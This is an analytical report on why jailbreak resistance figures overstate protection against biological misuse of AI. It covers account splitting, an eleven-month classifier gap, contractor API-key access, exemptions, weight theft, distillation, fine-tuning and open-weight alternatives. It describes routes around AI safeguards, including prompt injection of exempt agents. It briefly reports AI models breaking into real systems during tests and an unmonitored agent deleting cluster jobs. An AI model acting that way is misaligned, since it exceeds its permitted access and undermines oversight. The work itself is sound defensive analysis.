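Brown and colleagues, in the BSD paper, think identity checks could make using multiple accounts considerably less attractive. Each new account may need a separate payment method or verification, and frequent switching between accounts can itself look suspicious. They compare identity checks with the rules that require banks to verify their customers. But stronger checks would give innocent users less privacy and exclude people who cannot easily prove who they are. They would also do little to stop someone from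 using another person's verified account.

Monitoring request histories also requires storing them. Some business customers use AI models under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the content of their conversations. Companies with confidential information have good reasons to want this. A classifier guard can still block requests as they arrive, but the provider cannot later check whether a series of permitted requests was harmful in combination.

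Searching stored conversations, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring, would be a natural way to look for requests split across sessions and accounts. Anthropic explained in 2025 that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time guards because they have more time and computing power. But by February 2026, the company had given offline monitoring less priority.

Anthropic's investigators clearly still look at users' histories when something seems wrong, even though the company gave less priority to offline monitoring, whose stated purpose was to find jailbreaks. But the February report describes no routine system for judging ordinary users' histories, although it redacts one section on safeguards. So it is hard to credit Anthropic with much protection against requests spread over many sessions, beyond what the guard achieves by blocking topics.

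### The biology cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of this kind.

| Research | Users | How Anthropic noticed or traced them | What the biological guard did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant proposal to enhance a virus that mosquitoes carry | Virologists on a reseller platform, proposing work at a military institute | The guard blocked a request, which led to an investigation | Blocked every exchange about the proposal |
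| A study of how an animal virus adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Anthropic does not say | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant proposal on how a family of viruses evades immunity | One of more than a dozen customers sharing a reseller's account | Logins led to a network that Anthropic had already banned | Allowed the work |
| Computer design of molecules based on venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Anthropic does not say how it first noticed, but banned the account for evading regional limits | Allowed most of the work |
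| Computer redesign of toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Anthropic does not say how it first noticed, but banned the account for breaking its regional policy | Allowed most of the work |

These users were working scientists, whereas most published threat models involve novices. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and all of the research could have had legitimate uses.

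Anthropic does not describe a jailbreak that defeated its biological guard in any of the five cases. The controls that failed were meant to keep out users in unsupported regions. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the reseller platform in May, the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from accounts under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, and Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of the virus research. These events would not have changed a jailbreak resistance figure.

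The guard limited the help in some cases. Anthropic estimates that the researcher studying the animal virus got mainly clerical assistance, because the guard on its stronger models pushed the work onto Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. This is decent evidence that guards can reduce uplift in the areas they cover. However, when Claude would refuse a request, the reseller platform began sending it to other companies' models.

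In the other three cases, the guard allowed the work largely because Anthropic had designed it to. It is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were specialists doing research that could also lead to medicines. For the proposal on immune evasion, Claude Opus 5 wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Anthropic also diverts blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 5, so a user whose request is blocked may still get substantial help.

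When Anthropic discovered accounts misusing Claude for biology, it banned them, but in several cases Claude had already done much of the work by then, and at least one operator came back. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, was therefore too generous about biology when it reported that Anthropic had blocked each malicious activity it identified.

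The five cases show why context matters, although none is a clear example of someone deliberately splitting a weapons project into harmless questions. The researcher working on toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The virus project's original proposal was about enhancing the virus, but later documents described the changes as a loss of function. Someone reading only one of these exchanges might have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic's concern came partly from the institutions involved, the users' locations and the users' efforts to hide who they were.

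Stateful monitoring can also fail when several people share an account. More than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages through the reseller account in a few days. A monitor that treated them as one person could flag innocent requests from different customers as a single plot, or miss one customer's harmful project among everyone else's messages. The company therefore needs to detect shared accounts as well as people who use multiple accounts.

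Anthropic can report only the cases it found, so it is hard to say how common such cases are. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search started from institutions Anthropic already had reason to watch, so it would probably have missed a lone attacker with no connection to them.

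Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent, so it cannot be the only safeguard for this kind of research. The company now says safe access requires information about users and their institutions, and retaining enough data to detect misuse. That is a considerable change of emphasis from February, when it relied on the design of its safeguards to handle harmless-looking questions. For the most advanced biological capabilities, it thinks the only safe option is to restrict access to vetted users.

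## Access that does not pass through the tested safeguard

Restricting a model to vetted users lets some people use it with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Jailbreak tests provide little information about this access because they measure how often a safeguard stops the dangerous requests that reach it, but not what share of dangerous requests reach it.

If a guard sees a share *c* of attackers' dangerous requests and blocks a share *b* of those, then

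share of dangerous requests stopped = *c* × *b*.

Suppose *b* is 99.7%, as in Anthropic's automated test of the guard on Claude Opus 4, and *c* is 95%. The guard then stops 94.7% of dangerous requests. Making it perfect would add only 0.3 percentage points, whereas extending it to the remaining 5% would add about five. *c* depends on where attackers send their requests, so an unguarded platform with 1% of a company's traffic could carry most of the dangerous requests if attackers knew about it.

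### Eleven months without the biological guard

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes the clearest known failure of coverage. It happened on human feedback platforms, where paid contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms from May 2025, when the company introduced the classifiers, until April 2026.

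About 50,000 people had access this way and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for individuals or small groups with limited resources who want a known chemical or biological weapon, and the classifiers are meant to stop them. Someone in this category could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, according to a footnote.

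The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from these platforms, which looked the same as having no misuse. Finding this traffic later would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

Red-teaming did not reveal the gap, because bounty hunters attacked the guard where it was running. Anthropic published its best discovery rates in January 2026, in the middle of the gap, and they may well have been accurate for the traffic the guard covered. A much cruder test, sending one plainly forbidden question through every platform to check that something blocks it, would probably have found the gap on the first day.

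Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every message people had sent on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
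| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones. Anthropic itself considered a red-teaming job a plausible way for an attacker to get access, yet staff seem to have read only about 8% of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 35 of the 378 had involved misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. If only one had, the sample would probably have missed it. Reading the rest might not have settled whether any involved misuse, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous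 information, and a malicious one would leave much the same transcripts as an honest one.

Someone could also have received sustained help through many brief conversations, since each person had an average of about 2,700 exchanges over the period. This weakens the argument from short conversations. A search that scores transcripts one at a time could miss such help for the same reason that a guard can miss split requests.

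Even so, probably nobody used the gap to work on a weapon. Most of the contractors were presumably there for the pay and did not know the classifiers were off. If one person in a million would seriously attempt a biological attack, a random group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including one. That calculation fails if an attacker took the job to get access, but they would first have had to suspect that the access was worth having.

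### Why Anthropic changed its February rating

Anthropic raised its February 2026 risk rating to "low" because of the gap, even though the review found no clear misuse. Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in the original report, although the gap was already open when that report was published. According to the August report, the discovery also suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

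The incident seems to have revealed much more about how reliably Anthropic knew where the guard was running than about how easily someone could jailbreak it. Anthropic raised its estimate of past risk, although its jailbreak resistance figures did not change. thezvi similarly wrote that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had literally gone around them instead of jailbreaking them.

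Incidents outside biology support this concern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. By thezvi's account, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. In another case, an AI agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff noticed because the jobs were missing, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

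In each case, people assumed a control was in place when it was not, and they found out by accident or much later. Outsiders are even less likely to notice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a different part of the August report and is based only on Anthropic's document. The reviewers could have judged whether the document's arguments made sense, but not whether a classifier was running. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not used that power for the August report.

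Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web noted that no other developer had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gaps, but it is at least as likely that they have not looked or have not told anyone.

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a second problem with the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach the model's weights or any customer data. thezvi thought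 it unlikely that they had used the model for biological weapons. But a jailbreak test of Mythos Preview would have missed this route, because the contractors did not need a jailbreak.

### Exemptions for vetted users

Anthropic grants other exemptions on purpose. In October 2024 it described a plan for tiered access, in which it would assess how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial the partner's work would be. It called this a "compensating control", meaning that vetting the user would make up for weaker checks on their requests. By February 2026 Anthropic was vetting exempt users manually and expected its controls on exemptions to change.

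There is a good case for exempting legitimate researchers. When Anthropic loosened the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, it checked that the classifier would still generally block dual-use research. Some people doing that research are trying to develop vaccines or prepare for outbreaks, and the classifier can make the best model nearly useless to them. Without exemptions, Anthropic could help them only by loosening the classifier for everyone, including people who would never pass a background check. A careful exemption scheme may therefore give attackers less help overall, even though it creates a way around the classifier.

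How well this works depends on whom the company vets. Suppose it exempts a life sciences firm with 10,000 employees. It can check the firm's reputation, security and reasons for wanting access, but it can hardly judge the intentions of 10,000 people or stop all of them from losing their passwords. If each account had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 63%. Most thieves would want money or free computing, so the chance of a weapons project would be lower. But the risk still grows with the number of exempt people, which a jailbreak resistance figure does not include.

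According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Stored records are especially useful for exempt accounts, because no classifier blocks their requests as they arrive. An exemption can turn off blocking while leaving logging on, but the setting on the human feedback platforms did not do this.

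Vetting can also approve the wrong person even when nothing has been stolen. The users in Anthropic's September 2026 biology cases, for example, were working scientists. Scientific credentials are good evidence that someone can do the research, but much weaker evidence of what the person or the institution will do with it. A dangerous expert may therefore pass vetting more easily than a harmless amateur. A novice with no laboratory or employer would probably fail, so vetting protects better against novices, the threat that companies worry about most, than against experts.

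Exemptions become harder to control when the exempt user is an AI agent. An agent that reads web pages may encounter a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted to make it follow new instructions. An outsider could in principle use an exempt agent this way to get unguarded answers. Anthropic considers significant help with a biological weapon by this route extremely unlikely. Part of its argument is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents would already have a strong reason to do so for free computing, and no large operation of that kind seems to exist.

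That argument is stronger against a large operation than a small one. Someone stealing computing power needs to hijack agents constantly, while an attacker who lacks one piece of knowledge might need to succeed only once. However, the attacker would have to find an agent with a biology exemption, and probably few agents have one.

Trusted access can also involve a separate version of a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, through a programme for securing critical software. The February report also lists Claude Gov, a government version of Sonnet 4.5, among Anthropic's model variants. A red-teaming result for a public version does not measure how well the safeguards on these other versions work, even when the underlying model is the same. To judge the whole risk, a reader would need to know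 how many people use each version, which classifiers run on it and whether anyone reviews the records.

### Stolen weights and copied abilities

Someone who stole a model's weights could run and modify the model as freely as an open-weight one. Jailbreak resistance figures would not apply to the stolen copy, so protection against this threat depends entirely on keeping the weights secure.

Anthropic designed its current security standard to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover states that attack with previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can reliably stop them. It also excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion the same month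 it first applied the standard to a model, and called the revision minor.

The August report lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems and a requirement that two people approve any access to the model weights. The speed limit helps because model weights are very large files. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a terabyte would take more than nine days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the controls provide.

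A state that can steal model weights is a very different attacker from the novice in most threat models. Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so a stolen model would mainly help them make new ones. thezvi objected that making a task much easier still matters, even for people who could already do it. Novices might benefit later if the thief leaked the model. Anthropic judged this unlikely in February, but a single leak could give many people a copy without safeguards.

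Better safeguards could also make stealing a model's weights more attractive. When a company tightens its safeguards and checks its customers more carefully, unguarded answers become harder to get through the normal service, so the weights become more valuable to anyone who wants those answers. Stronger safeguards are still worthwhile, because stealing weights is far harder than typing a prompt, but more attempts at theft may offset part of the improvement in a jailbreak resistance figure.

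An attacker can sometimes copy a model's abilities without its weights. In a distillation attack, someone collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model can pick up some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the new model on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology.

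One of Anthropic's defences summarises the model's reasoning before users see it, so anyone trying to copy the model has less to learn from. Anthropic tested its defences by training other models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cyber-offence, but the results for biology were mixed, according to ai.rud.is. As of mid-July 2026, Anthropic applied the full set of defences only to Fable 5 and considered the set "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass it.

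The classifier guard should still limit distillation in biology, because someone copying the model cannot collect answers that the guard blocks. But the copied model might learn general skills from harmless answers and then apply them to questions that the original model would have refused. Anthropic's results are mixed, so it is unclear how far this goes. A test for universal jailbreaks would not measure this effect, since the person copying the model may never ask a forbidden question.

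### Fine-tuning through a provider

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers might use to get answers in a particular style or to make a model better at a specialised task. The customer supplies training examples, and the company uses them to train a private version of the model. This version differs from the model that red-teamers tested, and research has shown that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

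The provider can check a fine-tuned model at several points. It can reject harmful training examples, but only those its filter recognises. It can retest the finished model before the customer gets access, which examines the model's behaviour directly but covers only the questions in the test. It can also run a classifier guard whenever someone uses the model. The guard matters most for biology, because fine-tuning the main model does not change it.

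Some jailbreak resistance figures therefore carry over to a fine-tuned model better than others. A test that sends harmful questions directly to the guard, such as the one that gave 99.7% for Claude Opus 4, should remain a fair guide if the provider runs the same guard on the customer's version. The test would still be worth repeating, because a fine-tuned model may phrase its answers differently. A figure for the model's own refusals is much less likely to carry over. OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra seems to be such a figure, and a customer's training could change it even if nobody intended to make the model less safe.

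The launch figures for both models apply to the versions the companies released. They would cover a fine-tuned version only if the provider kept the guard on and tested it together with the fine-tuned model. A provider that sells fine-tuning could make its figures much more informative by stating whether the guard always runs on customised models and by repeating its jailbreak tests on a sample of them. It could also decline to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models, which would close this route but also prevent legitimate customers from customising those models.

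## Turning to open-weight and less guarded models

A person who can't get dangerous help from one model can try another. Even a perfect safeguard therefore removes only the model's advantage over the best alternative the person would use. That alternative might be an open-weight model or a closed model with weaker safeguards, like the two that FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke on non-biology requests. The reseller platform in Anthropic's September 2026 cases, for example, began sending requests to other companies' models when Claude would refuse them.

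### The most that blocking can remove

Take the earlier scores for people with an unguarded model (*S*₁) and people with only the internet (*S*₀), and write *A* for the score of people using the best available alternative. If everyone whom the safeguards block switches to that alternative, then

share of uplift removed ≤ (*S*₁ − *A*) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

In Anthropic's planning trial, people scored 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. If a free, unguarded model performed like Sonnet 4, blocking Opus 4 perfectly would remove 21 of the 38 points of uplift over the internet alone, or 55%, because people could use the free model instead.

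| Score with the best free alternative | Most that blocking Opus 4 could remove | Share of its uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, no better than the internet | 38 points | 100% |
| 42%, like Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 points | 55% |
| 55% | 8 points | 21% |
| 63%, like Claude Opus 4 | 0 points | 0% |

This is only an illustration, since Sonnet 4 is not an open-weight model. The trial was also imprecise. Opus 4's result had a margin of 13 points either side, which alone could put the 55% anywhere from 32% to 67%.

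Still, the example shows how a jailbreak resistance figure can improve a great deal while uplift barely changes. Suppose the safeguards on Opus 4 stop 95% of attackers, and everyone they stop switches to the model that scores 42%. The safeguards then remove 52.5% of the uplift. If they improve to stop 99.5%, their failure rate falls tenfold, but the share of uplift removed rises only to 55%.

### How often other models refuse

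The best evidence on the alternatives comes from SecureBio's benchmark *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts. Specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand and judged that models should refuse to answer 398 of them for ordinary users, because the prompts concern catastrophic harm or research that is easy to misuse. Models should answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including safe questions about sensitive subjects.

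Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%. An attacker would not have to search widely, because the most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker could also turn to closed models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the dangerous prompts, but the leading models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI answered around 60% between them.

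These figures count answers whether or not they are correct. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper limit on access to information, not as a measure of uplift. Many of the most permissive models are also older or smaller, so their answers may be poor, which would make them weak substitutes for guarded models.

Open-weight models have since become more cautious. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the American company's first open-weight model, Beam, gives BioTIER results for 13 open models. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

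The score for gpt-oss-120b is 14 points higher than the one Marshall and colleagues reported for the same model on the same prompts. OpenAI can't have changed the copies that people had already downloaded, so the difference probably comes from the testing. The two teams used different models as graders, for example. Small gaps between models on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of real differences.

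Closed models can change without a new release. Marshall and colleagues tested four of them again in July 2026, within three months of the first tests:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first test | Dangerous prompts refused, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini improved because of service-level blocking that did not appear in the first test. A blocked user's best alternative can therefore get better or worse within weeks, even if nobody releases a new model. The same changes can make a company's own resistance figures out of date.

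A high refusal rate also means less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because refusals are weak protection against anyone who can fine-tune the model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

How much substitution matters depends on how good the alternatives are. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open ones. It concludes that even the strongest safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available.

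The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. But 8 points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A lag in months measures how long ago some closed model reached the same score, not how far ahead the best closed model is now.

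*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning open models to the public questions, in which case the longer figure is the better guide. For cyber abilities, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months.

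None of these figures is specific to biology, but a rough check is possible because SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Reflection AI later ran three of the same tests on open-weight models. The GPT-5.5 scores below are SecureBio's, and the open-weight scores and expert reference points are Reflection AI's.

| Test | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 | Expert reference point |
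|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 56.2% | 59.3% | 33% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 64.7% | 61% | 31% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 47.9% | 14% |

Seven months after the GPT-5.5 test, the best open models scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on routine biology, slightly lower on pathogens and lower by a wider margin on rare expert knowledge. SecureBio had also recorded 56.2% on the rare-knowledge test for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, excluding questions it refused. Open models therefore seem to be at least eleven months behind in rare knowledge. The two teams used different graders and some different test versions, so the smaller gaps could easily be noise.

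Four months is therefore probably too short as a general figure for biology, though it may be about right for routine knowledge. SecureBio could produce a better estimate, since its public dashboard includes a biology index built with Epoch AI's method.

The lag may hardly matter for someone who needs only established knowledge. All 13 open models beat the expert reference point on the pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%. But this is a written test, and the Active Site trial showed that such scores can be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices in the lab.

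### What open-weight developers can do

The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on a classifier guard, so any lasting protection has to be built into the weights. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Removing a model's refusals can't expose knowledge it never learned, although someone could still try to teach the model that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, which was about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, used for the final stage of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

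The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood.

This was a large advance in tamper resistance, meaning how hard it is to restore a dangerous ability by modifying a model. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. Fine-tuning on that scale costs little compared with building a model, so a well-funded attacker could afford to fine-tune beyond what the model withstood.

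Filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Combining filtering with a method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material helped, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. This matters because much of the relevant science is already public, and a filtered model may be able to explain a paper it is given even if it can't recall the contents unaided.

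The models in the study were also small and weak by current standards. A much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from related material that the filter let through. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports that harmful knowledge may persist in models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text, even after developers filter out data on dangerous pathogens.

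At least one leading developer already filters training data by subject, though not for biology. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to preserve general coding skill, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Reflection AI's filtering for Beam mainly covered personal data and sexual content, and the company says it will add filters for individual harms in future models.

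Before releasing a model, developers can also test what an attacker could do with a modified version. OpenAI did this in its 2025 study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

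OpenAI's worst-case study is a much more relevant test for an open model than a jailbreak resistance figure, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. Its researchers also had far more skill and computing power than most attackers. But the study can estimate only the worst case they knew how to produce. An open release is permanent, and someone may later find a better way to train the model or connect it to better tools.

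Reflection AI's published biology tests measured Beam's knowledge and refusals, but not what it would do after someone had trained the refusals away.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Reflection AI justified releasing Beam on the basis of its marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that from existing models. Absolute risk also includes the risk from existing models. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which in its framework means no material change compared with similar open models.

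The company's evidence included a trial of 20 people with no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus in a laboratory, using only their assigned model. An expert graded the plans. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

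Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small, but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift. One high score among ten people is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The result is weak evidence about marginal risk, suggesting that Beam is no more dangerous than Kimi K3.

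Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for a single release decision, since Kimi K3 would still have been available if Reflection AI had withheld Beam. But when every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have added five points.

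A moving baseline favors closed models too, because their measured uplift falls whenever free models improve. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it credits a company's safeguards for withholding help that attackers can now get elsewhere.

Any judgement about open release must also consider its benefits. Reflection AI argues that outside researchers can inspect open models, find their weaknesses and make them safer, and that open release stops a few companies from keeping the benefits of AI to themselves. O'Brien and colleagues cite transparency, research and less concentrated power, and they released their own models so that others could study filtering. Moonshot says open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

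Biologists also have reason to want open models because more guarded models can refuse harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model in BioTIER, answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, whereas most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. A legitimate researcher whom Claude refuses can turn to an open model, as an attacker can. Open models would keep many of their benefits if developers filtered out a narrow set of dangerous material, but scientists who work on that material would lose some of those benefits.

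### What safeguards on one model still achieve

Attackers can switch to open models, which weakens the case for safeguards on closed ones, but there are several good replies. The most common is that safeguards give governments and companies time to improve defences, for example by screening DNA orders more carefully. If open models take six months to match a closed one, effective safeguards delay attackers' access to each new level of ability by about six months.

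The delay is worth having, but it may remove a shrinking share of the uplift. Suppose the uplift from the best closed model grows by two percentage points a month, and open models stay six months behind. Perfect safeguards would then remove a constant 12 points, which is half of the uplift when the total is 24 points but only a quarter when it reaches 48. The actual lag also changes, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it had widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

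Attackers also don't always choose the best tool. Some will give up after a refusal, or won't know which other models are good. In the planning example, suppose half of the people whom Opus 4 blocks switch to the model that scores 42%, and the other half go back to the internet. Perfect blocking would then remove 78% of the uplift instead of 55%. Nobody knows the real proportion. The reseller platform's operator went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude after Anthropic banned it, which suggests that at least some users don't see the free models as equivalent, though most of the platform's customers may have wanted Claude for ordinary work.

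Running a large model privately is another obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a novice is unlikely to have. However, smaller models need much less memory, and companies such as Fireworks and Together host open models for anyone who pays. A hosting company can monitor its users and add a classifier guard, but it doesn't have to. Hardware costs are therefore a better reason to expect few attackers to run the largest models privately than to expect few to use open models at all.

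One company's safeguards also reduce uplift more when other companies adopt safeguards too. Suppose the best alternative to Opus 4 scores 55%, and the next best scores 42%. Guarding Opus 4 perfectly can remove at most 21% of its uplift. If the developer of the better alternative also guards its model perfectly, that limit rises to 55%. Such safeguards work only on models whose developers keep control of the weights, and a single capable open-weight model can undo much of the gain.

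Finally, the most dangerous abilities may be ones that open models have not yet reached. A lag of a few months can coincide with a very large gap in a dangerous skill, as in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

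Biology may have a similar gap for experts. Open models trail closed ones most in rare expert knowledge, and Anthropic thought the unguarded version of Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. If no open model can do that yet, safeguards on Mythos 5 could remove most of the uplift it would give them. For a novice trying to make a known weapon, the closed models' lead is probably smaller, because the necessary knowledge is older and open models already do well on tests of it. Safeguards on the best closed models may therefore reduce expert uplift more than novice uplift, even though companies designed them mainly with novices in mind.

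## Evaluations that measure safeguards and uplift together

Jailbreak tests don't measure what the answers would let a person do, and most uplift trials use models without safeguards. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure both together, but the cheaper ones mostly provide weaker evidence about attackers.

### Trials with three groups

The most direct method is a randomised trial with all three groups: no model, a guarded model and the same model without safeguards.

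Anthropic's small 2025 trial is the closest published example, but the group using the guarded model also had a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The trial therefore tested how much a jailbreak helps someone who already has one. A fuller trial would add a fourth group with the guarded model and no tool. If that group gained nothing and the group with the tool gained a lot, the safeguards would work only while good jailbreaks stayed scarce.

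Harmless tasks make a trial safe, but a guard that blocks questions about weapons may let questions about a harmless stand-in through. The guarded and unguarded groups would then get the same answers, and the safeguards would appear to do nothing. When Anthropic tested the guard for Claude Opus 4, it blocked all the material from the company's own attack-planning trial but let through much of a public biology benchmark. To avoid this problem, researchers could use a dangerous planning task, which requires secrecy and vetted participants, or train the safeguards to treat a harmless topic as forbidden, much as Nikolić and colleagues did with mathematics. The second option is safer, but its results apply to weapons only if the safeguards work about as well on the harmless topic as on the real one.

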